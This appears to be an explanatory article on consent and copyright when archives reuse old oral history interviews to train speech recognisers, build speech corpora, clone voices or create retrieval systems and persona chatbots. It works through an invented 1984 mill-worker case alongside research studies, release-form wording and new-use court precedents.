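# Consent for Reusing Old Recorded Testimony to Train Voice and Persona Models

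## Recorded interviews and the question of new uses

Oral history is the practice of recording planned interviews with people about their own past, so that others can keep and use what they said. *OHA Core Principles* (2018), the basic statement of the Oral History Association, the professional body for oral historians in the United States, uses the term for both the interviewing and the resulting recordings. An interview may cover a whole life, or a single event or subject, in which case the interviewer picks people who know about it. Because memory shifts as people and their circumstances change, historians read interviews for how speakers came to understand events as well as for what happened. People told the past aloud before writing existed, but tape recorders arrived only in the 1940s, according to the University of Oxford's *Oral History research*.

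*Voices of the Mills*, at the Mill Museum in Willimantic, Connecticut, is a typical collection. In the 1990s the museum interviewed retired textile workers, managers and townspeople to record the last generation who had worked in the state's textile industry, most of which had gone. One of them, Edith Blackburn, was born in Lancashire in 1908, started at the American Thread Company in 1923 and later worked there for 27 years as a spooler. Her interview includes her opinions of the unions and of the town's other ethnic groups. A tape like hers therefore contains a good deal about other people as well as the sound of her voice.

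### Narrator, interviewer and archive

Oral historians call the person interviewed the narrator. The Oral History Association's *Principles and Best Practices Glossary* uses that word instead of "interviewee" to acknowledge that the person has agency. The interviewer researches the subject, asks open questions and follows up on the answers, but narrators also shape the conversation by deciding what is worth telling. Both voices are on the tape, and both people may hold rights in it. The National Park Service's *Considering Legal and Ethical Issues* treats an interview as a joint creation and therefore requires the interviewer to sign as well as the narrator.

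The archive, or repository, keeps the recording. It may be a university library, a museum, a community group's website or a family's private collection. It usually has little part in the interview, but it outlasts both the interviewer and the narrator. When somebody proposes a new use forty years later, the request goes to staff who probably never met the narrator and have only the tape and whatever paperwork came with it.

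### From cassette to website

Under the Oral History Association's *Oral History Best Practices* (2018), the interviewer meets the narrator before recording and explains the project's purpose, the procedure, the plans for keeping the interview and how it might be used. The session opens with a spoken lead-in that gives the names, date and subject. Sessions normally last at least an hour, and many interviewers plan for up to two.

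Practitioners disagree, with good reasons on both sides, about when a narrator should sign the legal form. Many oral historians prefer to wait until the interview is over, when both sides know whether anything sensitive came up. The Montana State University Library's *Oral History Handbook* recommends signing beforehand, because narrators may feel ambushed by paperwork that appears after they have talked.

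The interview then goes to the archive. The Oral History Association's *Archiving Oral History* (2019) describes how the archive first decides whether to accept the material (appraisal) and then takes legal and physical custody of it (accessioning). Staff describe the interview so that people can find it and, where they can, add a transcript or an index time-tagged to the recording. They also have to keep moving the sound to newer media, since every recording format eventually goes out of use.

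Decades can pass between the recording of an interview and its digitisation. UMass Dartmouth's *New Bedford Textile Worker's Strike of 1928 oral history interviews* consist of 55 interviews with strikers, strike leaders and their relatives, which a local committee recorded on cassette, mostly between 1980 and 1985. Committee member Daniel Georgianna transferred the collection to the university's archives in 1993. A set of compact discs followed in the early 2000s, and a specialist firm digitised the original cassettes in 2016. A striker who was eighteen in 1928 would have been 106 by then. Hardly any of the strikers can have lived to see the cassettes digitised or to learn how others might use the files.

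Many collections eventually go on the public web. The Mill Museum is now putting its digitised cassettes on its own site. In 1983, the filmmaker Martha Norkunas recorded the last generation of women to work in the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts. The Labor History Resource Project's history site based on those interviews, *And that’s how we did in the mill*, is now free for teachers and anyone else interested. Most narrators spoke so that people would listen, and online access serves that purpose. But online visitors no longer go through a reading room, where an archivist could ask why they wanted a recording.

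### Consent and release

Informed consent is the narrator's agreement to take part, with an understanding of the purpose, risks and likely uses. A release agreement is the signed document that gives an archive or interviewer rights to keep and use the interview, commonly by transferring or licensing copyright. Some archives combine the two in one document, according to Montana State University Library, so a single old signature may have to serve as evidence of both.

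Many older interviews have no signed release. The National Park Service describes the problem as epidemic among cultural institutions. It advises its archivists to make a good-faith effort to find the narrator or next of kin, to look for material that could cause harm if published, such as defamatory remarks, and to be cautious about distribution in the meantime.

### Voice models and persona models

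A voice model is software that learns from recordings of a person and produces new speech in that person's voice. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial Turkish system for which 20 to 30 seconds of reference audio worked best for an instant copy, and about two minutes of extra training brought the copy considerably closer to the speaker. An hour of interview holds many times that amount, though tape hiss and a talkative interviewer may make an old cassette poorer material than a clean modern clip.

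A persona model, also called a clone or digital twin, is software that answers as a particular person would, built from that person's recorded or written words. It usually rests on a large language model, the kind of text-generating software behind ChatGPT, supplied with material about that person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, distinguish persona models, which must imitate a person convincingly, from personalised assistants, which learn a user's preferences in order to serve that user. Developers often build persona models from interviews. One earlier project that they cite simply gave the model two hours of interview transcript, an ordinary length for an oral history.

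It is less certain whether these programs convince people who knew the person. Wellyanto and colleagues modelled one of their co-authors from ten years of private messages and tested the result on 20 of the co-author's friends and colleagues. When the program and a human friend both posed as the co-author, the judges picked the program in 7 of 10 rounds. When the program competed with the real co-author, they picked the co-author in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, guessing could have produced either figure. Archives also rarely have anything like ten years of messages for a narrator.

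A retrieval system can look much like a generative one to a museum visitor, but it answers questions by playing or quoting things the person did say, without composing new words. The USC Shoah Foundation built one, Dimensions in Testimony, from the testimony of Holocaust survivors. Visitors ask a survivor's image a question, and software selects a reply from a large stock that the survivor recorded in advance. Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory*, alongside newer chatbots that use generative software to pose as victims, including Anne Frank.

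Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, describe the same shift in the records that dead people leave behind, from profile pages that preserve those records to chatbots that can reply in the first person and voice models that can speak words nobody recorded. They examined the public pages of 93 products, from online memorials to voice-cloning tools, and found little information about consent or authority for 82 of them. They did not open accounts, so some of these companies may have checks that outsiders cannot see. Such checks are little help to a relative who wants to object but can see only the public pages.

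Museums noticed the problem before today's software existed. In *AI and the Future of History* (2017), the American Alliance of Museums asked whether museums that collect oral histories would one day routinely seek permission for AI versions of their narrators, and whether they should consult the families of narrators who had died. It recalled that James Vlahos had sought his family's permission before making "Dadbot", a chatbot of his father. Some archivists now build their systems with this in mind. Douglas Boyd, who runs the University of Kentucky's oral history centre, designed the new SpeakEZ system to be closed so that no interview content goes into machine learning, as he explains in the Oral History Association's *Author Interview* (2026).

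### An invented case: the 1984 tape

The following case is invented, though the collections above show that its early steps are ordinary. In 1984 an interviewer tapes a woman who has worked in a textile mill. She signs a form that allows "scholarly and educational" use of the interview, and the cassette goes to an archive. The archive puts the recording online in 2009. She dies in 2011, and a daughter survives her. In 2026 the archive receives three requests:

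- Request A: to train a speech recogniser, which is software that turns speech into text, on the tape.
- Request B: to clone her voice for an exhibition.
- Request C: to build a chatbot that answers as her.

Request A is the least conspicuous. The recogniser would learn from her speech along with many other people's, and someone who later used it to transcribe a meeting would neither hear her nor learn her name. In a similar real case, Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, ran about ten hours of interviews from Skagway, Alaska, through commercial transcription software. The interviews were recorded in the 1970s and 1980s without consent or deposit agreements. The researchers relied on the spoken permission of the collection's owner, who conducted the interviews and who they believe is the only speaker on the tapes still alive.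 His permission covered transcription under terms that bar the software companies from training on the audio, which is the use Request A proposes.

Request B would produce her voice saying sentences she never spoke. Even if the exhibition team wanted only a few accurate lines about the noise of the weaving room, the voice model could speak any other text typed into it, so the archive would have to consider who keeps the model after the exhibition closes. Rights in the old tape may not be enough to justify this use. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) cloned voices from existing speech collections that were covered by licences or research terms. It concluded that such terms do not necessarily amount to consent to new utterances in a person's voice, and it restricted its synthetic audio to approved, non-commercial research.

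Request C could go ahead with only a transcript. Visitors would type questions and read replies in the first person. Some replies would stay close to what she told the interviewer. Others would address subjects that never came up in 1984, perhaps a later strike or her feelings about her daughter, and the program would supply opinions for a woman who can no longer correct them. A retrieval system built from the same tape could not answer those questions.

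The archive could argue that it already has permission, since exhibitions educate and building a speech recogniser may well be research. The Oral History Association's glossary defines "educational purposes" broadly to include teaching, distance learning, private study and research. Under the same entry, however, an educational aim does not remove obligations about informed consent, and in 1984 no interviewer could have explained to a mill worker what a persona model was. The interviewer could not have told her about a website either, but the archive still put her on one. The Association holds that an archived interview can be used beyond its initial purpose with permission from both the interviewer and the narrator, but this narrator has been dead for fifteen years. The archive can ask her daughter, but she was not a party to the form and may not know what her mother would have wanted.

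Did the woman who signed in 1984 agree to any of the three requests? Can anyone now agree on her behalf to the ones she did not?

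## What voice and persona models take from a recording

The form the mill worker signed in 1984 might cover only one of the three requests, since each involves a different use of the cassette. Software can use such a tape in at least five ways. An engineer can train a speech recogniser on it, add it to a large general collection of speech, or copy the voice. A museum can cut it into clips that play in answer to visitors' questions. A developer can give the transcript to a language model and have it reply as the narrator.

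### Training a speech recogniser

To train a speech recogniser, developers cut an interview into segments a few seconds long and match each one to its line in the transcript. The software predicts the words in a segment, and after each prediction a training procedure slightly adjusts its weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to bring the next prediction closer. Nobody can play the woman's tape from the resulting file of weights, but her speech has changed the numbers a little, as has the speech of everyone else in the training set.

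Old interviews rarely come with a transcript that closely matches the recording. In *A Meeting of Two Worlds*, Simmons, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) found that oral history transcripts often have no time stamps linking them to the audio, and that some transcribers had tidied the narrators' grammar, so the text differed from what was said. Oral historians in New Zealand tend to write a time-coded summary instead of a transcript, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026). To grant Request A, an archive would probably have to do some work on the cassette first.

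MALACH is the fullest example of oral history used as training data. The US National Science Foundation funded the project from 2001 to 2006 to make the Shoah Foundation's testimony searchable. The archive holds almost 55,000 interviews, or about 115,000 hours. Listening to all of it would take 39 years at eight hours a day, so a historian looking for passages about one town needs software to find them. The speech was hard to transcribe automatically because many survivors had strong accents, switched languages without warning or became distressed as they talked.

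Engineers judge a speech recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. An early MALACH system, trained on 65 hours of testimony, scored 43.8%. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Speech Recognition* (2019), Picheny, Tüske and colleagues trained newer software on 176 hours from 674 interviews and reduced the rate to 21.7%, still about one error for every five words spoken.

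*The MALACH Corpus* (Picheny, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a transcription error rate of 13.5%. The researchers started with a model that other engineers had trained on some 60,000 hours of audiobook readings. Its error rate was 18.2% after further training on 15 hours of testimony and 15.9% after 153 hours. The rest of the improvement came from a statistical model of which words tend to follow one another, and from training on about 150 hours of untranscribed testimony, for which the software first wrote provisional transcripts.

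One more hour-long interview would make up less than one per cent of a training set that size, so a recogniser would take very little from any single narrator. An archive could therefore leave out a narrator whose wishes it did not know without making the recogniser much worse.

The files that engineers use to train a speech recogniser contain more than the finished recogniser does. The MALACH transcribers marked 522 passages of highly emotional speech in the training interviews, and Picheny and colleagues suggested in 2019 that similar marks in the unused interviews might be used for simple experiments in tagging emotion. The project also needed a pronunciation dictionary, and the engineers had to add the foreign names that survivors mentioned. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers and companies, now supplies the recordings and transcripts. *USC-SFI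 MALACH Interviews and Transcripts English* (Ramabhadran, Gustman and colleagues, 2019) contains about 168 hours from 682 witnesses, with one agreement for profit-making members and another for non-profit ones. Anyone who obtains it receives the witnesses' own voices as well as material for building software.

Training can also help the people whose speech it uses. Simmons and colleagues are preparing training data from the Joel Buchanan Archive in Florida, which holds more than 700 interviews with Black elders, some from projects of the 1970s. More than thirty million people grow up speaking African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, but linguists have few public recordings of it, and speech recognisers trained on little of it make more mistakes. A better recogniser would transcribe the narrators' interviews more accurately and work better for their grandchildren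 when they dictate messages. Simmons and colleagues list the narrators' existing consent as an advantage of public oral history collections, but people interviewed in the 1970s gave that consent long before the technology existed. Still, the finished recogniser does not identify them in ordinary use or attribute to them things they never said.

### Adding the tape to a general speech corpus

An archive may release its recordings for anyone to use instead of training one recogniser for one purpose, or a third party may collect them from the web. Speech engineers call such a collection a corpus. Users do not have to say what they want it for, and one corpus may be used in hundreds of programs.

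Many of the standard speech datasets come from LibriVox, a project whose volunteers read out-of-copyright books and give their recordings to the public domain. LibriSpeech, with about 1,000 hours, and the much larger MLS both consist of LibriVox audiobooks and contain no oral histories. The volunteers read other people's words, so the recordings reveal their voices but almost nothing about their lives. The volunteers also knew from the start that strangers could reuse the files.

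The Internet Archive, a free online library, is a more likely place to find oral histories. For *The People's Speech* (2021), Galvez, Diamos and colleagues searched it for audio with a transcript and a licence permitting commercial use. They found 52,500 hours in 76,503 files. Software then matched the transcripts to the audio, cut the recordings into pieces of around 15 seconds and discarded those that didn't match closely enough, which left about 31,400 hours. The matching took three days and cost an estimated $3,000. Their first estimate for labelling 100,000 hours by hand was about $5 million.

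The People's Speech probably includes some oral histories, but this is uncertain. Galvez and colleagues don't mention them in their list of the kinds of recording they found, which includes sermons, court recordings, podcasts and historical documentaries. But when they used software to sort the transcripts by type, it labelled 10,794 hours "Interview", the second-largest category and about a fifth of the total. That label could cover oral histories as well as broadcast interviews. More than half of the hours are works of the US government, which are in the public domain, and federal agencies also record oral histories.

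At least one text dataset includes oral histories. *YIELD* (2026), which supplies material for programs that draw information out of people by asking questions, uses oral histories from the US National Archives, the Kennedy Library's collection from returned Peace Corps volunteers, and NASA's Johnson Space Center. Developers of such programs presumably care as much about the interviewer's questions as about the narrator's replies.

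Galvez and colleagues took care over copyright. They left out recordings whose licences ruled out commercial use or altered versions, and they avoided YouTube because lawyers warned that its terms might forbid downloading. But a licence comes from whoever holds the rights in a recording, or claims to, and for an oral history that may be the archive rather than the speaker. Suppose that in 2009 the archive had put the mill worker's interview and a transcript on the Internet Archive, perhaps to help schoolteachers, under a licence that lets anyone share and adapt a work with credit. The interview would have met every condition of the search.

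Baidu, the Chinese search company, collected 12,000 hours of reading aloud from 9,600 people on crowdsourcing platforms for its Deep Speech recogniser. In 2018 it tried to publish the recordings for other researchers. The speakers had signed up to provide speech for software, but Galvez and colleagues report that a legal review concluded their agreement covered Baidu's own use but not public release or unrestricted commercial reuse. Baidu had no practical way to ask thousands of people for new permission, so it never released the data.

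Since then the collections have grown, and they no longer need transcripts. *Introducing the Unsupervised People's Speech dataset* (MLCommons, 2025) describes more than a million hours of Internet Archive audio, in which software detected over 821,000 hours of speech in at least 89 languages. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, released the dataset in January 2025. Software can learn from such audio by hiding parts of a recording and predicting what belongs in the gaps, so an untranscribed cassette that would have been little use to engineers in 2005 is now good training material. MLCommons expects the dataset to help with low-resource languages and unfamiliar accents, and mentions speech synthesis as a likely use.

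A model trained on a million hours of recordings will not normally reproduce any one narrator, but anyone who downloads the training corpus can play a narrator's clips and extract them to build something else. If the archive later withdraws the interview, the downloaded copies remain, as does whatever earlier models learned from it.

### Cloning a voice

Voice cloning software learns how speech works in general from recordings of thousands of other people. It then needs only a small amount of the narrator's recorded speech to sound like her.

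The Turkish company whose system is mentioned in section 1 offers both of the usual methods. For an instant clone, the user supplies a short recording and the text to speak, and the model imitates the recording without any change to its weights. The other method continues the training on one to five minutes of the person's speech and produces an adapter, a small file of extra weights that makes the general model speak in that voice. The adapter is itself a voice model and works without the recording.

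Saygili and colleagues measured how close the copies come, using software that turns a recording into a list of numbers describing how the voice sounds. The similarity between a real recording's list, *a*, and its clone's list, *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the two point the same way. Instant clones scored 0.56 with five seconds of reference audio and between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. In a separate comparison on four speakers, instant clones scored about 0.65 and adapters 0.77.

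The company's identity check provides a rough benchmark for those numbers. When the company compared real recordings from 13 people, a threshold of 0.45 wrongly rejected 0.5% of genuine matches and wrongly accepted 0.45% of impostors. An instant clone would usually score above that threshold if the two measurements are comparable. The company seems to think a clone could pass the check, because its service refuses to synthesise any sentence currently in use as a check. People might still hear a difference. Saygili and colleagues have not run a listening test with many listeners, so their scores show only that the voices are similar as measured by software.

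Old tapes can be hard to clone from. Background noise 12 decibels below the speech made instant clones skip between 29% and 49% of the words. Reference audio longer than 30 seconds also made the clones worse, and at two minutes the output was close to gibberish. More audio did not always help adapters either. One trained on nearly ten minutes of a speaker resembled that person less than one trained on 78 seconds. The hour of talk on the 1984 cassette would therefore be useful mainly because it is likely to contain a clean half-minute.

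Libraries have already tried this with oral histories. At the State Library of Queensland in Australia, Maberley (2023), in *Voices from the Collection*, set out to build generative speech models from the library's holdings, partly to counter the biases of existing software. Maberley (2023), in *Datasets in detail*, explains how the recordings became training data, using among others a set of interviews about the flash floods in Toowoomba and the Lockyer Valley:

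1. Software checks the sound quality. Some narrators had spoken by telephone, which cuts off the higher frequencies.
2. An editor removes hiss and hum from the recording.
3. A recogniser transcribes the interview, marks the time of each word and works out who is speaking.
4. A script cuts the audio into sentences, writes out numbers in full and saves each speaker's sentences separately.

In one of the interviews, a resident of Spring Bluff says five years after the flood that the recovery has been a lot of hard work. Her sentence became segment 1 in a folder of her speech, and the interviewer's speech has its own folder.

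The library hoped to capture some of the tone and regional variation of Queensland speech with a single consumer graphics card. In *Collections as Models*, Maberley (2023) expected fully natural speech to be out of reach. A synthetic voice can sound regional without sounding like a particular person. But folders sorted by speaker would work equally well for copying the voice of one resident of Spring Bluff, and the amount of speech needed for that has since fallen to a minute or two.

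For Request B, the Turkish company's rules would block training an adapter but not making an instant clone. Before it trains an adapter, the company requires the voice's owner to read a random sentence aloud within 15 minutes, and compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. The mill worker died in 2011, so she cannot do that. For an instant clone, the user only has to state that the speaker has consented. An exhibition team that sincerely believed the 1984 form was enough could make that statement and have a clone of her voice the same afternoon.

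### Playing back recorded answers

Dimensions in Testimony, the Shoah Foundation's retrieval system, is the model for most other systems of its kind. The interviewers worked from a list of questions that visitors of different ages and knowledge might ask. Gamber (2025), in *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*, reports that each survivor's recording has answers to well over 1,000 questions. The first interviews used more than 100 cameras and cost $2.5 million. Later the team took a smaller mobile rig to survivors' home towns. More than a dozen museums now use the recordings.

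The software learns to match questions with clips. According to Lee and colleagues, people put extensive work into training the algorithm that selects the answers.

The survivors understood what they were making, and the work was hard on them. Aaron Elster wore the same clothes every day for a week and sat still for hours under bright lights. Sam Harris answered questions for five or six hours a day and had to change his soaked shirt at the hourly breaks. Gamber quotes both men on why they continued. Harris wanted people to be able to ask him a question in fifty or a hundred years and get his answer. Few narrators of older interviews probably agreed to such a specific use.

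The Museum of Jewish Heritage in New York opened a related installation in January 2025, with the Shoah Foundation as a partner. Mann Publications' *Museum of Jewish Heritage Launches New AI Installation and Web Resource* describes interviews with ten survivors aged 90 to 98, whose answers the system plays unedited. Several survivors may answer the same question, so visitors can hear how much their experiences differed.

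Masha Pearl runs The Blue Card, a charity for Holocaust survivors that helped develop a similar hologram of the survivor Sonia Warshawski. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI is preserving Holocaust survivor stories. But should it be trusted?*, Pearl says that the system stops if Warshawski never answered a question, and that this silence is the whole point. Survivors decide what to tell and what to leave out, and software that fills the gaps overrides that decision even if every sentence it invents is plausible.

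The argument against generated testimony is a good one, but it does not make playback neutral. Todd Presner and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, point out in the collection by Lee and colleagues that Dimensions in Testimony also creates a feeling of talking with the dead, through careful staging of questions, answers and gestures. Visitors respond to that feeling. Gamber watched twenty people question Renée Firestone's recording and found that they felt freer to ask about sensitive matters than they probably would have with Firestone in the room. The software also selects which answer follows each question. If somebody asked the mill worker whether she had been happy, and the system played her account of one bad winter, it would give a wrong answer in her own words.

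The 1984 tape would make a limited retrieval system. It holds about an hour of answers to one interviewer's questions, whereas the Shoah Foundation planned for more than a thousand questions. Most visitors would get no answer, or a long passage only loosely related to what they had asked. An archive could still let people search the interview by question and hear the relevant minute, but a good index already does nearly the same thing.

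Some chatbots search a transcript for relevant passages and then have a language model write a reply from them. Developers call this retrieval too, but the reply is a new text, so these systems belong with persona models.

### Composing new answers

The simplest way to build a persona model is to place the transcript in the prompt, the text a language model is given before it answers, with an instruction to reply as the narrator. The model's weights do not change, and the link to her ends when the operator deletes the transcript. A developer can also train a model further on her words, as with a voice adapter, which stores some of her manner of speaking in the weights. Either way, the software combines what she told the interviewer with what the model learned from an enormous amount of other people's writing.

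In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured how much an interview contributes to predicting a person's survey answers. An automated interviewer talked with each of 1,052 people in the United States for two hours about their lives and opinions. A language model then used each person's transcript to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Because people don't always answer such surveys the same way twice, the participants took it again two weeks later. They matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, and the model matched those answers about 69% of the time. Dividing the model's rate by the participants' rate gives a score of 0.85.

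For an archive, the more important result is that the model still scored 0.71 when it received only basic demographic facts in place of the interview. The interview improved the predictions considerably, but a large part of the model's success came from knowing what people of a certain age, sex and background tend to think. On subjects the tape didn't cover, a chatbot of the mill worker would answer like an average woman of her generation and trade, in the same confident first person it used to repeat things she had said. A visitor could not tell which answers came from her testimony without checking the transcript.

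Park and colleagues could check their predictions because their participants were alive and had filled in the survey. Wellyanto and colleagues could show theirs to their co-author's friends. An archive can do neither when the narrator is dead. Predicting answers to a multiple-choice survey is also much easier than simulating conversation, where wording and tone matter and an invented anecdote may do more harm than a wrong survey answer.

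The errors are also unlikely to be random. Presner's group finds that language models writing about the Holocaust often get well-documented facts right, but they also leave out important details, avoid politically charged words and steer accounts of atrocity towards resilience and hopeful lessons. The same habits would fit too easily into an exhibition about a closed mill. If the woman had spoken bitterly about the company or the union, a persona model might well make her sound nostalgic.

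There is still a serious case for building a persona model. Gamber describes how visitors who questioned Firestone's recording followed their own curiosity, often asking clusters of related questions, rather than the chronological order of an interview. A persona model gives visitors the same freedom with narrators who died before anyone could film them, at a price an archive could afford. Few institutions can spend millions of dollars on a single set of interviews, and it is too late to film the mill worker's generation. An archive that values access may prefer a clearly labelled approximation to a tape nobody plays. The section on narrators who have died discusses whether anyone should make such a likeness of a survivor of persecution.

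### Where the three requests fall

Request A counts as training a speech recogniser, as long as the archive keeps control of the file. If the developer wants to publish the training set, the archive would be contributing to a general corpus and could no longer rule out uses like Request B. If the developer of Request C's chatbot also had the cloned voice from Request B, the chatbot would speak its invented answers in her voice. Nobody has asked for a retrieval system, but the archive could offer the exhibition team one instead of a clone.

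| Use | What goes in | What the software learns or stores | What comes out | Does the output identify the narrator? | Can it put new words in her mouth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a speech recogniser (Request A) | Short clips with matching text, from many speakers | Small adjustments to shared weights | Transcripts of other people's speech | Not in ordinary use | No |
| Adding the tape to a general speech corpus | The recording, with or without a transcript | The corpus keeps the clips; models that use it keep adjusted weights | Whatever later users build | The clips do; most models do not | Not by itself, but any user could clone her from it |
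| Cloning a voice (Request B) | About 20 to 30 seconds of clean speech, or one to five minutes for an adapter | A reference clip, or an adapter for her voice | New speech in her voice | Yes, to anyone who knew her or reads the label | Yes, any text |
| Retrieval system | Recorded answers and a set of likely questions | Links between questions and clips | Her own recorded words | Yes | No, though it can attach her words to the wrong question |
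| Persona model (Request C) | A transcript; no audio necessary | The transcript beside a language model, or weights that have adapted to her words | New text in the first person | Yes, if it carries her name or story | Yes, including opinions she never gave |

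## What release agreements grant

The archive can license a clone of the mill worker's voice, or give her transcript to a chatbot developer, only if it holds the rights to do so. For most interviews, those rights come from a one-page release agreement, which mainly affects copyright, the power to control copying, publication and adaptation of a work.

In the United States, the narrator owns the copyright in an interview from the moment of recording, and interviewers normally ask her to sign it away, according to *Who Owns Oral History?*, a chapter in On the Line, an online book from Trinity College in Connecticut. The interviewer has a share too. In Britain, according to the East Midlands Oral History Archive's *Data protection, copyright and ethics*, the speaker owns the copyright in her words, which lasts for 70 years after her death, and whoever made the recording owns a separate copyright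 in it. A British archive could therefore own a tape and the copyright in the recording and still need permission to print a paragraph of what the speaker said.

### How the forms changed

Columbia University has been standardising oral history practice since 1948. Columbia University Libraries' *An A-to-Z of Oral History at Columbia* (2024) describes how the university's collections reflect differing ideas of consent and how its release forms changed over time. *Thoughts on Oral History*, a 1950s article in *The American Archivist*, lists agreement on ownership and use among the steps in producing an interview, along with preparation, recording and transcription.

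A release form could be very short. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Oral History Gift and Release Agreement* is little more than one sentence, in which the narrator transfers "all my right, title, interest and literary property rights" in the interviews to the university's archives, "to be used for scholarly purposes". That copy's file number begins with 82, and another release from the university with the same sentence has a number beginning with 87, so narrators were probably signing it at about the time the mill worker signed hers.

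Later forms list particular uses. Oberlin College's *Release Form for History 268 Oral History Projects* (2001) lets students post a paper based on the interview on the college and local public school websites. The East Midlands sample form covers schools, lectures, CD-ROMs, radio, television and worldwide publication on the internet. Women's League for Conservative Judaism's *Oral History Release Form* (2024) includes "Migration to new technology" in a list that otherwise consists of research, teaching, broadcasting, publication, performance and deposit in an archive. People who write such lists can name only the technology they know about, and even the 2024 sample does not mention artificial intelligence.

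Revising a release form doesn't change the permissions in forms that people have already signed. The Science History Institute's *Oral History Standard Release Form* includes a note that earlier versions differed and that the version an interviewee signed governs access to that interview. An archive with forty years of interviews may hold a dozen different sets of permissions, so its staff would need to find the form an interviewee signed before answering a request to reuse the recording.

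### Gift, transfer, licence or no form

The Oral History Association's *Formal Agreement (release form)* lists deeds of gift, transfers of copyright, nonexclusive licences, permission-to-use agreements and Creative Commons licences. The most important difference is who owns the copyright afterwards.

A deed of gift makes the interview the archive's property. Under US law a person can own a tape without owning the copyright in its contents, so a careful deed also transfers the copyright. The Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's *Oral History Deed of Gift Agreement and Copyright Release* transfers both and leaves space for the narrator to write in restrictions.

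After a full transfer, a narrator may need the archive's permission to print her own story in a family history. This troubled the historian who wrote the Trinity College chapter. He had taken up oral history to strengthen communities, but the usual guidelines required him to ask people who had freely offered their stories to give up some of their rights.

Under a licence, the narrator keeps the copyright and permits the archive to do certain things. If the licence is nonexclusive, she can give others the same permission. Both transfers and licences can be broad. The National Park Service's release, according to its *Oral History Resources*, gives the agency the right to distribute, reproduce, display and publicly perform an interview, and to create a derivative work from it. A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation or the film of a novel.

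The archive's right to make derivative works comes closer to Request C than anything in the other forms, because a chatbot's replies would be based on the narrator's transcript. But copyright protects the wording of her account, not the facts and opinions in it. A reply that used none of her sentences might not be a derivative work, in which case the archive's right would be irrelevant.

Creative Commons licences are standard public licences that let anyone share a work under stated conditions. The Trinity College chapter recommends them because the narrator can keep her copyright while the public gets access. She can also rule out commercial use or altered versions. The main drawback for generative models is that the licence gives everyone permission, and she cannot revoke it for people who follow its terms.

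The current version, 4.0, does not license publicity or privacy rights. The licensor waives any such rights she holds, but only as far as necessary for people to use the work as the licence allows. That waiver might affect a narrator's voice if she granted the licence herself, but an archive that granted it would have none of her rights to waive. If the 1984 interview had ended up in a speech corpus under an archive's licence, as the last section imagined, engineers could lawfully copy the clips but would not have obtained any right to imitate her.

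A narrator who signs no release form normally keeps her copyright, which passes to her heirs. The Skagway recordings that Cochran and colleagues transcribed have no release forms. The man who made them presumably owns the copyright in his own questions, but the study relied on his spoken permission for the speech of eight narrators as well. He confirmed that permission on 28 August 2026, again not in writing. No ethics board reviewed the study.

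They limited the risk in other ways, publishing only statistics and keeping the audio and transcripts private. But the software companies received the narrators' names and short biographies along with the sound, because the study tested whether that information improved the transcripts. Google's free tier, which the researchers did not use, allows the company to use customers' content to improve its products and to have people review it. An archivist who uploaded a tape through the free tier could therefore grant something close to Request A without realizing it.

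The collector's permission seems a reasonable basis for making private transcripts of tapes that would otherwise be hard to search, but it would be a poor basis for Request B because he cannot license other people's voices. A later section covers tracing heirs who could sign now.

### What the usual phrases cover

"Scholarly purposes" and "educational purposes" describe why someone may use an interview, but don't specify what they may do with it. A university laboratory training a speech recogniser for research would fit either phrase fairly well, but a company developing dictation software to sell would not. A museum exhibition is educational, but few people would call the museum's radio advertisement for it educational if the advertisement used the narrator's cloned voice.

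Another problem with the Alaska sentence is that the narrator transfers all her rights and then adds a purpose. The archive could read the purpose as an explanation of the gift, which would make it the owner for every use. Her family could reply that she transferred the rights only for scholarship, so any other use infringes her copyright. A court might also read the purpose as a promise, which would make commercial use a breach of contract. The narrator may not have thought about the difference between these readings.

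The Pennsylvania form lets the organisation use the interview for "research and educational purposes". The organisation may cite, quote, publish or edit the interview, or broadcast it "in any medium" it thinks appropriate, which covers cable television, streaming and podcasts. Many contracts add a phrase such as "any medium now known or later developed", so that nobody can object simply because a format is new. An archive with that wording has a strong case for putting an old cassette online. But the phrase covers new ways to deliver the interview, and it does not clearly permit training a voice model that produces statements the speaker never made.

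"Migration to new technology" most naturally means copying a recording to a newer format before the old one becomes unplayable. A developer could argue that a language model is a new technology, but after a migration the archive should still have the same interview.

The scope of permission to edit is less clear. Audio editors can now replace a muffled word with a synthetic one in the speaker's own voice. An archive could reasonably call that repair editing, but if it generated a whole sentence, it would be doing what Request B proposes. The Pennsylvania wording does not indicate where editing stops.

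### How courts read old grants against new media

The nearest US precedents are "new use" cases about films and books, in which someone had acquired rights under an old contract and the parties disagreed about who could use the work in a new technology. In *Random House, Inc. v. Rosetta Books LLC*, Stein (2001) reviews the leading decisions of the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, then applies them to e-books.

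The motion picture rights to the play *Maytime*, granted in 1930, eventually reached the film company MGM. MGM licensed the film for television in 1958, and the holder of the play's remaining rights sued. Judge Henry Friendly ruled for MGM in 1968. He thought it hopeless to reconstruct the parties' intentions from nearly forty years earlier, so he relied on the contract's broad wording. He held that a licensee could pursue any use that reasonably fell within the medium described. He also feared that if each side could block the other, the public might never see the work in the new medium.

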